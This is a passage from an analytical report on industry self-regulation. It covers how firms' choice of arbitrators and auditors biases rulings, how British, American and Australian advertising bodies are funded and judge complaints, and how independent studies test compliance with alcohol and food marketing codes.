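A firm that knows more than its customer can get a more favourable arbitrator even when both sides can strike the same number of names. Suppose a hypothetical list ranks ten arbitrators from 1, the most generous to customers, to 10, the most favourable to firms, and each side strikes four. If both sides know the arbitrators' records, the firm strikes 1 to 4, the customer strikes 7 to 10, and either 5 or 6 gets the case. If the customer knows nothing and strikes at random, the firm still removes 1 to 4. The remaining arbitrators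 then have an average rank of 7.5, and the firm can use its rankings to push the choice higher.

Egan and colleagues measured how favourable real arbitrators were to firms by comparing what each awarded with what others awarded in similar cases at the same place and time. They allowed for factors including the type of complaint, the financial product, the size of the claim and the adviser's past misconduct. An arbitrator one standard deviation more favourable to firms awarded 14 percentage points less of what the customer had claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

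For 536 cases the researchers also had the original random lists. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average ones. If both sides were equally well informed, favouring firms should not have improved an arbitrator's chances of selection.

The lists make it less likely that these arbitrators simply attracted weaker claims, because they allow a comparison between arbitrators who were available for the same case. Until 2007 each side could strike as many names as it liked. FINRA then limited strikes to four per list, and firms' advantage fell by more than half, as expected if they had gained from knowing whom to strike. Customers who hired lawyers specialising in investor arbitration also got more generous arbitrators than customers who represented themselves.

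These comparisons show which arbitrators were more generous than others, but they cannot show whether arbitrators as a group awarded too little, because nobody knows the correct award in each case. This matters because arbitrators compete for work. If firms know the arbitrators' records and customers don't, each arbitrator who wants more cases has a reason to be slightly more favourable to firms than the others on the list, so the whole group moves towards the firms.

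Egan and colleagues built a mathematical model to estimate this second effect. In the model, arbitrators care about both fairness and earning fees. They estimate that customers would receive about $60,000 more on average if neither side helped select the arbitrator. About 60% of that difference comes from firms' skill in striking names, and the other 40% from arbitrators competing for firms' approval. A well-informed customer can reduce the loss from firms' striking skill but not the loss from this competition, because every arbitrator on the list has already adjusted to it. The $60,000 estimate depends on assumptions about what arbitrators would consider fair, so it is less certain than the finding about who gets selected.

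### Whether reputation keeps hired judges accurate

Defenders of hired auditors and arbitrators can reply that such people depend on their reputations for work. A certificate from an auditor known to lie is worthless, so even an auditor the firm pays has a reason to be accurate.

In Gujarat, however, factories wanted reports that would keep the regulator away, so an auditor could win business with a reputation for leniency. A reputation for accuracy also had some value. Duflo and colleagues cite a companion study of theirs that found some evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices. False reports still became common. The regulator cared most about accuracy because it relied on the audits, but it had no part in hiring the auditors.

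Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few audit firms, but they add that recent American experience shows it is not reliable without regulatory oversight. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

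Arbitration is the best example of reputation keeping judges even-handed. Earlier studies of disputes between unions and employers found that arbitrators decided cases similarly. Both sides knew the arbitrators' records and would reject anyone who favoured the other side, so arbitrators had to stay even-handed to get work. In investor disputes only one side knows the records, so competition for work leads arbitrators to favour that side.

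Reputation also cannot make judges correct a bias that they don't notice. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how much conflicts of interest have compromised them. The laboratory agents' poor guesses about their own bias fit this view. But the agents had only a few dollars to lose, and a professional who fears a lawsuit or the end of a career may try harder. Reputation is most likely to help when the people who rely on a ruling can discover that it was wrong and take their business elsewhere. Random checks can help them discover errors, but don't give them any say over who gets the next job.

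### Industry money and industry choice of judge

Whether industry funds a scheme is separate from whether firms choose their own judges. Suppose the government paid for the whole gym complaints panel described earlier but let each gym pick the panel member who hears its case. The large chain could no longer threaten to withdraw a quarter of the funding, but a panel member who wanted more cases would still need to please gyms. Now suppose instead that every gym has to pay a levy and a clerk assigns panel members by lot. Gyms would provide all the money, but no gym could reward or drop a particular panel member.

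Higher pay might attract better judges and make them more independent, but it can have the opposite effect when firms choose the judge. In the arbitration model, doubling arbitrators' pay would lower customers' awards by $45,000 on average, because each appointment would be worth more and arbitrators would compete harder for firms' approval. Auditors in Gujarat's new system received higher fees and became more accurate, but the factories could no longer choose them and the colleges were checking their work. Higher pay is therefore safer when firms have no say in who receives it. If an AI developer picks its own safety auditor, paying the auditor through a central fund would leave the more damaging problem, the developer's choice of auditor, in place.

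Collective industry funding can still do harm when judges are assigned independently. Gujarat's factories contributed nothing to the pool that paid the auditors, so they could not argue for a smaller budget or fewer repeat visits. An industry that funds its own judges can argue for both, and none of these studies measured how much harm that does.

Random assignment also doesn't determine who gets onto the list. About 40% of the arbitrators that Egan and colleagues studied had worked in the securities industry. Those who had been the subject of customer complaints tended to award customers less, and those the industry had fired tended to award more. If an industry's own staff decide who is eligible to judge, they can fill the list with people who see cases as firms do, and a random draw from it will still produce a lenient judge.

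## How advertising bodies write codes, raise money and rule on complaints

In Britain, the United States and Australia, the advertising industry pays for bodies that judge its own advertisements. These bodies publish their procedures and many of their results, so outsiders can see who appoints the judges, who pays them and what happens to firms that lose. In Britain and Australia, most of the judges come from outside the industry, but in the United States, a company that appeals a ruling usually faces a panel made up mostly of other advertisers.

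### Britain: an industry code and a mostly lay council

Two industry committees write the British codes. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) covers non-broadcast advertisements, and the Broadcast Committee of Advertising Practice (BCAP) covers television and radio. Most members are trade bodies. Another committee comments on proposed rules from the consumer's point of view, but it can only advise.

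The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies the codes. A levy on advertising spending funds both the ASA and CAP, according to *The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA)*, a page by IAB UK, one of CAP's member trade bodies. A separate board, Asbof, collects the levy. In ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, the ASA's chief executive writes that Asbof is trying to "future-proof" this funding because the advertising business has changed so much. He also warns that the industry, including the online platforms, cannot take its stake in its own regulation for granted.

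The ASA Council decides whether an advertisement has broken the code. It has a chair and 12 other members, whom the ASA lists by name and background. Eight are independent of the industry, including journalists, lawyers and a former head of the consumer group Which?. Two of the other four come from advertisers, one from agencies and one from the media. Members serve at most two three-year terms and earn up to £20,500 a year. Because the Council is a standing body, an advertiser cannot choose who hears its case, so members don't have to compete for work as the brokerage arbitrators did.

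Under the ASA's *Council Member Candidate Pack 2025* (2025), independent Council members must not have worked to a significant extent in advertising, now or in the past, which is stricter than ruling out only current ties. The rule is hard to apply because nearly every company advertises. For example, the Council's chair, a former cabinet minister, is also a non-executive director of the bank Santander UK.

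Funding and judging are also less separate than the organisation chart suggests. The Council's media member is a retired Google executive who has long served on Asbof's board. He helped arrange the deal under which Google contributes to European advertising regulators, including the ASA. He is only one of 13 Council members, but a separate funding board protects the judges less if people move between it and the Council.

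In a 2015 House of Lords debate, a speaker argued that a lay majority did not make the ASA independent, because Asbof appointed its chair, the chair alone seemed to appoint the other members, and an industry committee wrote the codes (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th October 2015*, 2015). The ASA now advertises all Council posts, which partly answers the complaint about appointments, but an industry committee still writes the codes.

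Public authorities also have some influence. Ofcom has a role in broadcasting, and CAP's chair names the gambling and medicines regulators as backstops in their own fields. Parliament can overrule the industry's drafters. It passed restrictions on advertising less healthy food that took effect in January 2026, and CAP wrote the guidance on how the ASA would probably apply them.

### The United States: staff decisions and appeals to other advertisers

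The American advertising industry founded the National Advertising Division (NAD) and its appeal body, the National Advertising Review Board (NARB), in 1971. BBB National Programs, the non-profit organisation that runs both, says the industry was responding to calls for government regulation. NAD staff make the first decision in each case.

The NAD's standard is narrower than the British codes. Under BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), the NAD reviews national advertising for truth and accuracy, and this review covers misleading advertising that encourages harmful stereotypes. Its mandate excludes taste, morality and political advertising. It can also decline complaints that are too technical for it to analyse properly or that it thinks do not justify the expense.

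Companies pay to complain to the NAD about their competitors. BBB National Programs' *Challenge Process* lists fees for 2026 from $8,400 to $82,950, depending on the challenger's revenue, the type of case and whether the company is a "National Partner". The fees cover part of the cost of the reviews. This gives the NAD a reason to keep complainants satisfied, whereas the gym panel in the earlier example had to worry about the firms it judged. But a company can be the complainant in one case and the target in another. Verizon has recently challenged AT&T and T-Mobile, and AT&T has challenged T-Mobile.

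An NARB panel usually has three members from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one public member. Three votes decide a case, so the advertisers can outvote the other two. In fast-track cases the panel can have as few as three members. NARB's chair selects the panel and excludes anyone whose employer competes directly with the advertiser. Each side may object to a panel member but has to give a reason. This makes the process harder to exploit than brokerage arbitration, where the right to strike arbitrators without giving a reason favoured the firms.

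Four advertising trade associations and BBB National Programs nominate the panellists. The 2026 pool has 93 members, 15 of them new (BBB National Programs, 2026). The five new public members are all current or retired academics in advertising, journalism or communication. One is also a faculty adviser to the American Advertising Federation, one of the nominating associations. They may be well qualified to judge advertisements, but they are not typical consumers. BBB National Programs' *NARB Panel Members* gives an older count of 47 members from advertisers, 34 from agencies and 16 from the public.

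The advertiser has an automatic right to appeal, but the challenger needs the NARB chair's permission and must show a substantial likelihood that the panel would reach a different result. A mistake in the advertiser's favour is therefore harder to correct than one against it. The panel does not have to defer to the NAD's findings, but it cannot consider new evidence.

### Australia: members of the public as judges

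In Australia, the advertisers' association (AANA) writes the main code, and a separate body, Ad Standards, handles complaints with the industry's support. The two are closely connected, since the chair of Ad Standards' governance committee is also an independent director on the AANA's board (Ad Standards, *Review of Operations 2024*, 2025).

A Community Panel, whose members represent the public, makes the rulings. Mediaweek's *Who knew we were this prudish* (2025) describes the panel as a diverse group of Australians. There are also Independent Reviewers. Unlike the NAD, the panel rules on taste and on what the community will accept. MinterEllison's *Selling fashion* describes a complaint about a video in which a model cycled through a European city without a helmet while putting on lipstick and drinking coffee. The panel applied Australian standards of health and safety and upheld the complaint.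 The fashion company withdrew the advertisement.

*Ad Standards complaints jump 26%* (Psihogios, 2026) calls the Australian body independent, while The Independent (2025) calls it industry-run. Both descriptions are fair, because members of the public judge the advertisements and the industry writes the code and supports the system.

| | Britain | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | CAP and BCAP, committees of industry bodies | BBB National Programs sets the procedures; the test is truth and accuracy | The AANA, the advertisers' association |
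| Funder | Levy on advertising spending | Companies, partly through fees for complaints and appeals | The advertising industry |
| Adjudicator | ASA Council: a chair, 8 independent members and 4 from the industry | NAD staff; on appeal, usually 3 advertisers, 1 agency member and 1 public member | Community Panel of members of the public |
| Sanction | Advertiser must change or withdraw the advertisement; published ruling | Recommendation to change or stop the claim; publicity | Published finding; advertiser asked to change or withdraw the advertisement |
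| Backstop | Ofcom for broadcasting; other regulators in their own fields | Referral to the Federal Trade Commission or other authorities | Public enforcement of general consumer law |

The industry funds all three bodies. The British Council and the Australian panel have lay majorities, while NARB's panels draw their members largely from the industry. None of the three systems gives outsiders control of the rules.

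### Apple's "Available Now" claims

The NAD's 2025 review of Apple shows how a case can run when the advertiser cooperates. The review concerned Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone 16. Apple's web page had the words "Available Now" above descriptions of tools for making images, sorting notifications and using ChatGPT, and of new abilities for the voice assistant Siri.

The NAD opened the case through its own monitoring programme, which does not require a competitor's complaint and produces roughly 20% to 25% of its cases each year. When choosing these cases, it considers, among other things, whether an issue is new and whether consumers can evaluate the claim themselves. Under the NAD's standard timetable, an advertiser has 15 business days to supply evidence for its claims.

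Apple had released many of the features in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. The NAD announced its decision on 22 April, in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025). It found that readers would take "Available Now" to mean that everything listed was ready when the phone launched, and that Apple lacked proper support for this when it first made the claim. Apple's footnotes and small print were too hard to notice and too far from the claim to correct it.

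The new Siri features had still not been released, and Apple told the NAD during the review that they would miss their original schedule. Apple changed its promotional material and permanently withdrew a video demonstrating the features. The NAD therefore did not rule on the Siri claims, but it will treat those claims as if it had recommended that Apple stop making them. Apple disagreed with the findings about features that were available by then, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

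Apple's advertising became more accurate, and other companies got a warning about announcing AI features too early. But the NAD cannot order refunds, so people who had bought a phone because of the claims got nothing from its decision. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) notes that the NAD had already examined claims at issue in a later class action, *Landsheft*. The NAD reviewed only what Apple had told customers, not whether the features were safe.

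### When an advertiser refuses

An American advertiser can decline to take part in a review, but the NAD then refers the case to a public authority, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and issues a press release. It has announced that it will refer Kalshi, which lets people trade on the outcomes of events. Legal Reader's *National Advertising Division Will Refer Kalshi to Regulatory Authorities* reports that the NAD had been asking about Kalshi's use of influencers and affiliates.

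BBB National Programs says that the FTC gives its referrals priority and that companies often return to the NAD after first refusing. These referrals give the NAD more influence than its own penalties would. But the FTC decides for itself whether to act, so the pressure a referral puts on an advertiser depends on how much the advertiser fears the FTC.

An advertiser can also agree to comply and then change very little. Verizon complained that T-Mobile was advertising savings it could not support. The NAD recommended that T-Mobile drop the claims, and NARB rejected T-Mobile's appeal. T-Mobile disagreed but promised to comply. Verizon then complained that the revised advertisements still carried the same message, and in October 2025 NARB asked for further changes. T-Mobile agreed again, then advertised savings of "up to 20%" with a disclaimer about "built-in benefits", and Verizon filed another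 complaint.

In January 2026 NARB concluded that T-Mobile had not made a genuine attempt to comply. It had decided to refer the case to the FTC, but T-Mobile then said it planned to ask the NAD to reopen the case and consider new evidence. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026) describes these events but does not mention a completed referral. Each revision gave T-Mobile more time to advertise while NARB examined the new wording.

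AT&T challenged the NAD's own rules at about the same time. Companies that take part agree not to use NAD decisions in their advertising. AT&T ran a commercial that counted up past findings against T-Mobile, and in October 2025 the NAD told AT&T to remove it (BBB National Programs, 2025). AT&T sued, arguing that the NAD's rules were largely not binding. It also claimed that television networks had already pulled the commercial, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Sues Advertising Watchdog, Says Recent Campaign Did Not Violate Rules*. If so, an NAD decision can have real consequences even without the FTC, provided that media companies respect it.

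AT&T's lawsuit gave T-Mobile a reason to refuse another review, in which AT&T was challenging T-Mobile's claims about 5G capacity. T-Mobile said it could not trust AT&T with confidential information while AT&T was denying that the rules bound it, according to Cord Cutters News' *T-Mobile Faces FTC and State AG Referral After Refusing NAD Inquiry*. AT&T dropped its case in December 2025 after the NAD agreed to retract its cease-and-desist letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025). A voluntary scheme depends on its largest members accepting its rules, and in this case one of them was able to get the scheme to withdraw a demand.

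### What the annual figures show

The ASA publishes the most detailed results of the three. In 2025 it resolved 40,119 complaints about 25,397 advertisements. ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* gives the outcomes:

| Outcome | Advertisements |
|---|---|
| Closed without investigation | 22,220 |
| Informal investigation, action taken | 2,728 |
| Informal investigation, no action | 66 |
| Formal investigation, complaint upheld at least in part | 279 |
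| Formal investigation, complaint not upheld | 30 |
| Formal investigation, case withdrawn | 74 |

The ASA upheld complaints in 73% of its formal investigations, but those investigations covered only 1.5% of the advertisements. It closed 87% of cases without investigation. The outcome table does not give reasons, so readers can't tell how many of these complaints were groundless, how many concerned something the code allows, and how many the ASA considered too minor to pursue. The table also has no separate line for referrals to public authorities.

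Australia's Community Panel assessed 254 advertisements in 2025, from 5,256 complaints, and found 91 (36%) in breach. This can't usefully be compared with the British rate for formal investigations, which is twice as high, because the ASA informally settles most of the problems it investigates, so the few cases that reach a formal ruling are a selected group. The Australian complaints also concern different subjects, most often sex and nudity, followed by violence.

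The number of complaints about an advertisement is a poor guide to what is wrong with it. The most complained-about Australian campaign of 2025, for "zombie-proof" Kia cars, drew 86 complaints, mostly from people who thought it would frighten children. The panel did not find it too scary, but ruled that one version broke the rules on motor vehicle advertising because of how it showed a remote parking feature.

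Most of the ASA's corrections no longer start with a complaint. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects online advertisements and uses AI to flag those that may break the rules. Staff check the flagged advertisements, decide what to do, and feed what they learn back into the system. In 2025 the system scanned nearly 60 million advertisements. The ASA and CAP report that proactive work took 45% of the ASA's regulatory resources by the end of that year, up from 5% in 2012, while complaints casework fell from 67% to 38%.

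The ASA's work led to 22,383 advertisements being changed or removed in 2025. The complaint cases in the table account for only about 3,000 of these. The 2024 total was 33,903, according to Gordons' *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025), and the ASA's *Annual Report 2024* attributes 94% of that total to proactive work with the monitoring system.

The annual total of changed or withdrawn advertisements depends heavily on which products the ASA scans for, so the fall of about a third between 2024 and 2025 does not show that advertising improved. ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* counts only 197 such advertisements outside prescription-only medicines between January and June, down 91% on a year earlier. That count probably leaves out many advertisements changed after complaints, but it suggests that medicines, including weight-loss injections, made up much of the annual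 total.

### Speed, cost and compliance

Supporters of these bodies can point to decisions that come much faster than most court judgments. The NAD's fast track decides simple cases within 20 business days. In one such case, Verizon objected to AT&T's claim that "everyone" could get a free iPhone 16 Pro. The NAD announced its recommendation on 25 September 2025, and the appeal panel announced its own six weeks later, on 6 November. The ASA aims to complete formal investigations within 60 or 115 days, depending on the type of case, and it met these targets in 89% of non-broadcast cases in 2025.

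The NAD's standard track is slower. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, written arguments take 35 business days, meetings another 15 and the decision 20, for a total of 70 business days, or 14 weeks, before any appeal. This may still be quick for a legal dispute, but it is longer than many advertising campaigns.

Members of the public can also complain to the ASA without a fee or a lawyer, and they make nearly all of the complaints it receives. Consumers could file NAD challenges free of charge in 2016, according to BBB National Programs' *NAD/NARB Filing Fees to Increase, Effective Feb. 1, 2016*, and the current fees apply to challenges between companies. A fee of $50,000 is small for a telephone company that might otherwise have to sue a rival. Small companies pay less, and BBB National Programs can waive fees in cases of hardship, but an appeal now costs at least $31,050 without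 a waiver, according to its *National Advertising Review Board*.

A complaint that costs little to make may also get little attention. Most complaints from the British public end without an investigation, while an American company that pays for a challenge can submit pages of argument and evidence and meet the NAD's staff. The American system is therefore better suited to advertising claims that hurt a competitor than to those that cost many consumers a little each. The NAD's monitoring cases partly make up for this.

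The bodies' compliance rates are the strongest figures in their favour. BBB National Programs says that companies voluntarily comply with its recommendations in more than 90% of cases. The ASA reports that it enforced 97% of its formal investigations in the first half of 2025, up from 92% a year earlier. A ruling can also influence companies that were not part of the case. After the ASA ruled against airlines, it checked 140,000 advertisements in April 2024 and found only five that did not comply, according to Gordons.

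The British figure covers only formal investigations, and there were just 383 of those in 2025. The American figure covers cases that ended in a decision, so it may leave out companies that refused to take part. It also depends on when the NAD counts compliance, because T-Mobile had promised to comply before NARB found that it had not. Measuring how much the airlines changed would require a count from before the rulings.

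The ASA's surveys of whole markets are more informative because they do not start from complaints. The ASA collected nearly 6,000 alcohol-related advertisements from early 2025 and used large language models to check them against all the alcohol rules. Experts then reviewed any advertisements that the models flagged. About 96% appeared to comply, but 48% of the advertisements for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, often because they did not clearly state the alcohol content. Because the ASA's own experts were applying the industry's code, re-ratings of alcohol advertisements by outsiders are a useful check on such results.

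### What a complaint-led system misses

A complaints system can miss misleading advertising that works because people don't notice it. In a report published in May 2025, the ASA examined posts from 390 British influencers on Instagram and TikTok. About 57% of their advertisements followed the disclosure rules, up from 35% in 2021, while another 34% had no disclosure. A viewer who mistakes a paid post for a friend's recommendation has no reason to complain, so the ASA's complaint totals would understate how many people were misled.

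The number of complaints also depends on the medium. In 2025 the ASA received 15,137 complaints about 3,840 television advertisements, or about four per advertisement. The average for online advertisements was just over one. Large audiences see the same television commercial, so somebody is likely to report it even if only a few viewers object. An online advertisement may reach only a small group of people chosen for their interests or worries, and if none of them reports it, it doesn't appear in the figures.

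Automated monitoring reduces this problem but does not remove it. The ASA used the results in 36 proactive projects in 2025, so somebody still had to decide which products and rules to examine. The system can only flag advertisements it captures. Checking whether a post has the label "Ad" is also easier than checking whether a claim about a product's performance is true, because the evidence for the claim may be in the advertiser's files.

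Complaints and monitoring can only find breaches of existing rules. Britain's new restrictions on advertising less healthy food ban paid online advertisements for identifiable products, but allow brand advertising that shows no such product and exempt businesses with fewer than 250 employees. A parent who complained about a fast-food brand's online campaign could therefore lose. Adjudicators can sometimes stretch a rule to cover a new practice. In 2025, for example, the ASA ruled that the phrase "weight-loss injections" can amount to advertising a prescription medicine even if no product is named.

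Another weakness is that rulings can arrive after a campaign has ended. Suppose a misleading claim earns a company an extra $1 million a month and the NAD takes 14 weeks to rule against it. By then the company has made more than $3 million from the claim, and it can keep all of it because the NAD cannot impose fines. If the company permanently withdraws the claim before anyone complains, and confirms this to the NAD in writing, the NAD will not open a case. The statistics would count the first campaign as a success for self-regulation if the company complied with the ruling, and they would leave out the withdrawn claim.

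## Independent checks on alcohol, food and medicines marketing codes

The ASA's own experts found that about 96% of alcohol advertisements appeared to comply with its code. Outsiders who apply alcohol codes often find far more breaches. Other researchers have measured what food advertising children still see after companies promise to limit it, and what happens to drug companies that lose a case under a marketing code.

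A scheme can fail in three ways. Its panel can be lenient and clear advertisements that break the code as written. Its code can be weak, so that a company can obey every rule and still do what the public wanted to stop. Its penalties can be weak, so that a company that loses its case still profits from the breach.

### Nine Australian advertisements, judged again

The simplest way to test whether a panel is lenient is to have someone else judge its cases. Between May 1998 and April 1999, members of the Australian public made 11 complaints about nine alcohol advertisements. The Advertising Standards Board, the forerunner of today's Community Panel, ruled that none of them broke the general advertising code or the alcohol code.

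Jones and Donovan (2002), in *Self-regulation of alcohol advertising*, asked eight marketing academics to judge the same advertisements under the same codes, without telling them the rulings. A majority of the academics saw breaches in seven of the nine advertisements, and a majority of a class of advertising students saw breaches in all nine. An earlier version of the study, Jones (2000), *The decline of ethics or the failure of self-regulation?*, used five expert judges, who also disagreed with the Board on seven advertisements.

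These results suggest that the panel was lenient. The judges taught marketing or were studying advertising, so it is hard to dismiss them as campaigners against alcohol. But nine advertisements are a small sample, and because people had already complained about them, they can't show how common breaches were. Even when most judges found a breach, they may not have agreed on which clause the advertisement broke.

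The Board's procedure may also have discouraged complaints. When people contacted the Board, it sent them copies of recent decisions before they complained in writing. At that time, all 11 complaints in those decisions had been rejected.

*How effective is the revised regulatory code for alcohol advertising in Australia?* (Jones, Hall and Munro, 2008) repeated the comparison after the alcohol code was revised, and found that the Board's rulings still differed from the views of independent experts. *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?* (Noel and Babor, 2016) reviewed tests of this kind. In 1986 and 1987, the Board's predecessor rejected all but one of the complaints about 16 advertisements that members of the public had judged in breach. In 2004 and 2005, the Board upheld none of the complaints about 14 advertisements that experts had judged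 in breach.

Australian adjudicators later upheld more complaints, about a quarter of the 157 they reviewed between 2010 and 2012. A separate Australian board received 200 complaints in 2012 and 2013 and upheld 136 at least in part. Its 122 members came from public health, medicine, law, marketing and other fields. The two panels heard different complaints and may have applied different rules, so their membership may explain only part of the gap.

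Evidence from other countries is mixed. In five European countries, complaint bodies upheld five of 47 complaints about advertisements that youth panels had judged attractive to young people. In Denmark, however, an alcohol policy network won 37 of the 59 complaints it made between 2000 and 2005.

Noel and Babor also cite a report by the Marin Institute, a non-profit critic of the alcohol industry, on the American spirits industry's review board. The board was three times as likely to rule against advertisements from companies that had no representative on it. Complaints from within the industry were 12.7 times as likely to succeed as complaints from outsiders. This looks like favouritism, though rival companies may also know the code better and bring stronger cases.

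### American beer advertisements under the brewers' own code

*An Empirical Evaluation of the US Beer Institute's Self-Regulation Code* (Babor, Xuan and colleagues, 2013) applied the code of the Beer Institute, the brewers' trade association, to all 289 beer advertisements that aired nationally during American college basketball tournaments from 1999 to 2008. Many students too young to buy beer watch these games.

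Four members of the team first screened the advertisements and set aside 41 that at least three of them thought were free of breaches, though these still counted in the total. Fifteen public-health professionals then rated the other 248 on 39 items. They estimated, for example, how old an actor looked and how many drinks a character was likely to have. About a month later they rated everything again, this time with access to their own earlier ratings and the group's averages. This is a form of the Delphi technique, which uses feedback to bring experts closer to a consensus.

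The team turned the ratings into verdicts in three ways. The strictest method counted a guideline as broken if at least eight of the 15 raters saw a breach of any part of it. The second required a majority to agree on the same item. The third used the group's average rating, which typically had to reach about 3.7 on a five-point scale of agreement for a breach to count. If eight raters chose 4 ("agree") and seven chose 2 ("disagree"), the majority method would find a breach but the averaging method would not, because the average would be about 3.1.

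| Version of the code | Majority see a breach of the same guideline | Majority agree on the same item | Average rating passes the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, all guidelines | 74% | 70% | 48% |
| 1997, without technical guidelines | 64% | 52% | 35% |
| 2006, with or without technical guidelines | 62% | 52% | 37% |

Under the 1997 code, which applied for most of the period, advertisements were not supposed to show anyone drinking. Raters found that 53% of the advertisements broke this rule, and the Beer Institute dropped it in 2006. The two versions of the code give almost the same results if this rule and a few technical ones, such as those about criticising competitors' beer, are left out. An industry can therefore raise its compliance rate by deleting a rule it often breaks, without changing its advertisements.

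Babor and colleagues do not report how closely the raters agreed on these advertisements, though they say their earlier work found the procedure highly reliable. One of those earlier studies, *A New Method for Evaluating Compliance with Industry Self-regulation Codes* (Babor, Xuan and Damon, 2013), tested the Delphi method and estimated that it needs at least 15 raters. According to Medical Xpress (2013), both health professionals and members of vulnerable groups found violations in that study.

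The majority rule protects the results against random mistakes. If each rater independently had a 5% chance of wrongly seeing a breach in an item, the chance that eight or more of the 15 would do so is less than one in a million. The rule gives no protection if the raters share a strict reading of the code. The feedback between rounds also encourages agreement, so a second-round consensus is weaker evidence than 15 separate opinions would be.

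### Why violation rates run from 0% to 100%

*Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) compared 19 studies, including the beer study. All 19 reported evidence of violations, and 17 calculated a violation rate. Five of those 17 started with advertisements that researchers already suspected of violations, and all five reported a rate of 100%. Such studies can test whether a panel recognises a violation, but they can't measure how often companies commit one.

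The other 12 studies used random samples or complete sets. Their rates ranged from 12% to 86% for television and from 0% to 52% for magazines. One study of digital marketing found 74%. Later work on social media has also produced high rates. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, a review of such research, cites a small sample of Facebook advertisements in which 82% broke at least one guideline.

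The results vary too widely for an average to mean much. A study of British television alcohol advertisements found 86% in violation, whereas the ASA reported 99.7% compliance for alcohol advertisements across all media in 2009. The samples differ, but a gap that large also suggests that the people judging the advertisements understood the rules differently.

### Whether outside raters are too strict

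An alcohol company could reply that public-health researchers dislike its advertising and read the codes too strictly. The wording of the beer code partly supports this reply. One rule forbids claiming that people "cannot obtain" social, professional or other success without beer. An advertisement full of popular people drinking beer doesn't literally claim this, yet the raters found 39% of the advertisements in breach of the rule under the strictest method and 15% under the averaging method.

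The rule against showing the act of drinking has the same problem. Babor and colleagues acknowledge that, read literally, an ad breaks it only if someone sips and swallows on screen, which rarely happens. The raters saw people holding open cans and inferred that they were drinking.

Some of the researchers also have their own commitments. Babor and colleagues recommend a scoring method that finds more violations, because a missed violation could harm vulnerable people. This is not a neutral way to measure compliance, though it may be a sensible policy for a health agency. Babor co-wrote both reviews and was a guest editor of the journal supplement that published them, Addiction's *The Regulation of Alcohol Marketing* (2017). Alcohol Research UK and the Institute of Alcohol Studies gave money to the supplement. Noel and Babor also misdescribe the 1998–99 Australian test when they write that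 the complaints apparently never received a ruling. Jones and Donovan report that the Board ruled on all nine advertisements and cleared them.

But these commitments cannot explain all the results. Jones and Donovan's judges came from marketing and still disagreed with the Board. Researchers who want tighter rules also do not always find many violations. Three studies of American magazine advertisements found violation rates of 4%, 2% and zero.

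Some findings were also the same under all three scoring methods. About 13% of the advertisements broke the beer code's rule against showing people drinking excessively, irresponsibly or illegally. None showed Santa Claus or encouraged drunk driving, which the code also forbids. The raters could evidently recognize when a brewer had kept a rule, at least when the rule was specific.

I would therefore put little weight on the 74% figure and more on the 13%. Even the 13% figure depends on what counts as excessive, so rules about numbers or times are a better test.

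### Rules that need no interpretation

From 2003 the American alcohol industry's codes barred advertisements where more than 30% of the audience was under the legal drinking age. Checking compliance with this limit does not require a judgement about what counts as "excessive". *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* covers alcohol advertisements shown in 25 large American markets in 2010, during national programmes popular with young people. Almost a quarter of them exceeded the limit in the local audience. These programmes are not typical of all television, and an advertiser who looked only at national audience figures might have missed some of the breaches, but a strict reading of the code cannot explain them.

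The same research separates the effect of breaking the rule from the effect of the rule itself. If companies had removed the advertisements above the 30% limit and not replaced them, young people's exposure to alcohol advertising on these programmes would have fallen by a third. A 15% limit, which American scientific advisers had recommended, would have cut it by 54%. About a fifth of the exposure therefore came from advertisements that only the stricter limit would have stopped. No panel could have corrected this, because the code itself was weak. The industry's limit has since fallen only to 28.4%, according to *Harmful Marketing*, an article on marketing and health.

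Japanese television is a better example of compliance. The industry's code bars alcohol advertising at certain hours, and *Patterns of alcohol and alcohol-flavoured non-alcoholic beverage advertisements* found no alcohol advertisements on free channels during those hours. But almost 30% of the advertisements for alcohol-flavoured soft drinks ran during those hours. The code sets no restricted hours for these drinks, although companies are supposed to treat them like alcohol.

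### Food companies that keep their pledges

Weak codes are easiest to see in food marketing. Many large food companies have pledged to advertise only healthier products to children. Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein's 2013 review found that industry-sponsored evaluations showed companies largely keeping such pledges, while independent researchers continued to find a lot of advertising for unhealthy food.

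Both can be right, because they measured different things. Aprifel's *Junk food advertising to children*, a summary of the review, explains that the scientific papers used a single definition of unhealthy food, while each company used its own, which favoured its products. One cereal company allowed itself to advertise cereals with up to 35 grams of sugar per 100 grams, while the scientific papers classed a cereal as unhealthy above 20 grams. If the company advertises a cereal with 30 grams to children a thousand times, its auditor will report 1,000 compliant advertisements, all of which an independent researcher will count as unhealthy.

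Other limits on a pledge's scope widen the gap. A pledge may cover children's programmes but not a talent show that the whole family watches, or television but not packaging. It also doesn't bind companies that never signed it. The review praised many companies' efforts but found that the pledges covered too few kinds of media, defined marketing too loosely, left out many big food companies and were hard to enforce. Even an honest audit of every advertisement under such a pledge could leave these problems unexamined.

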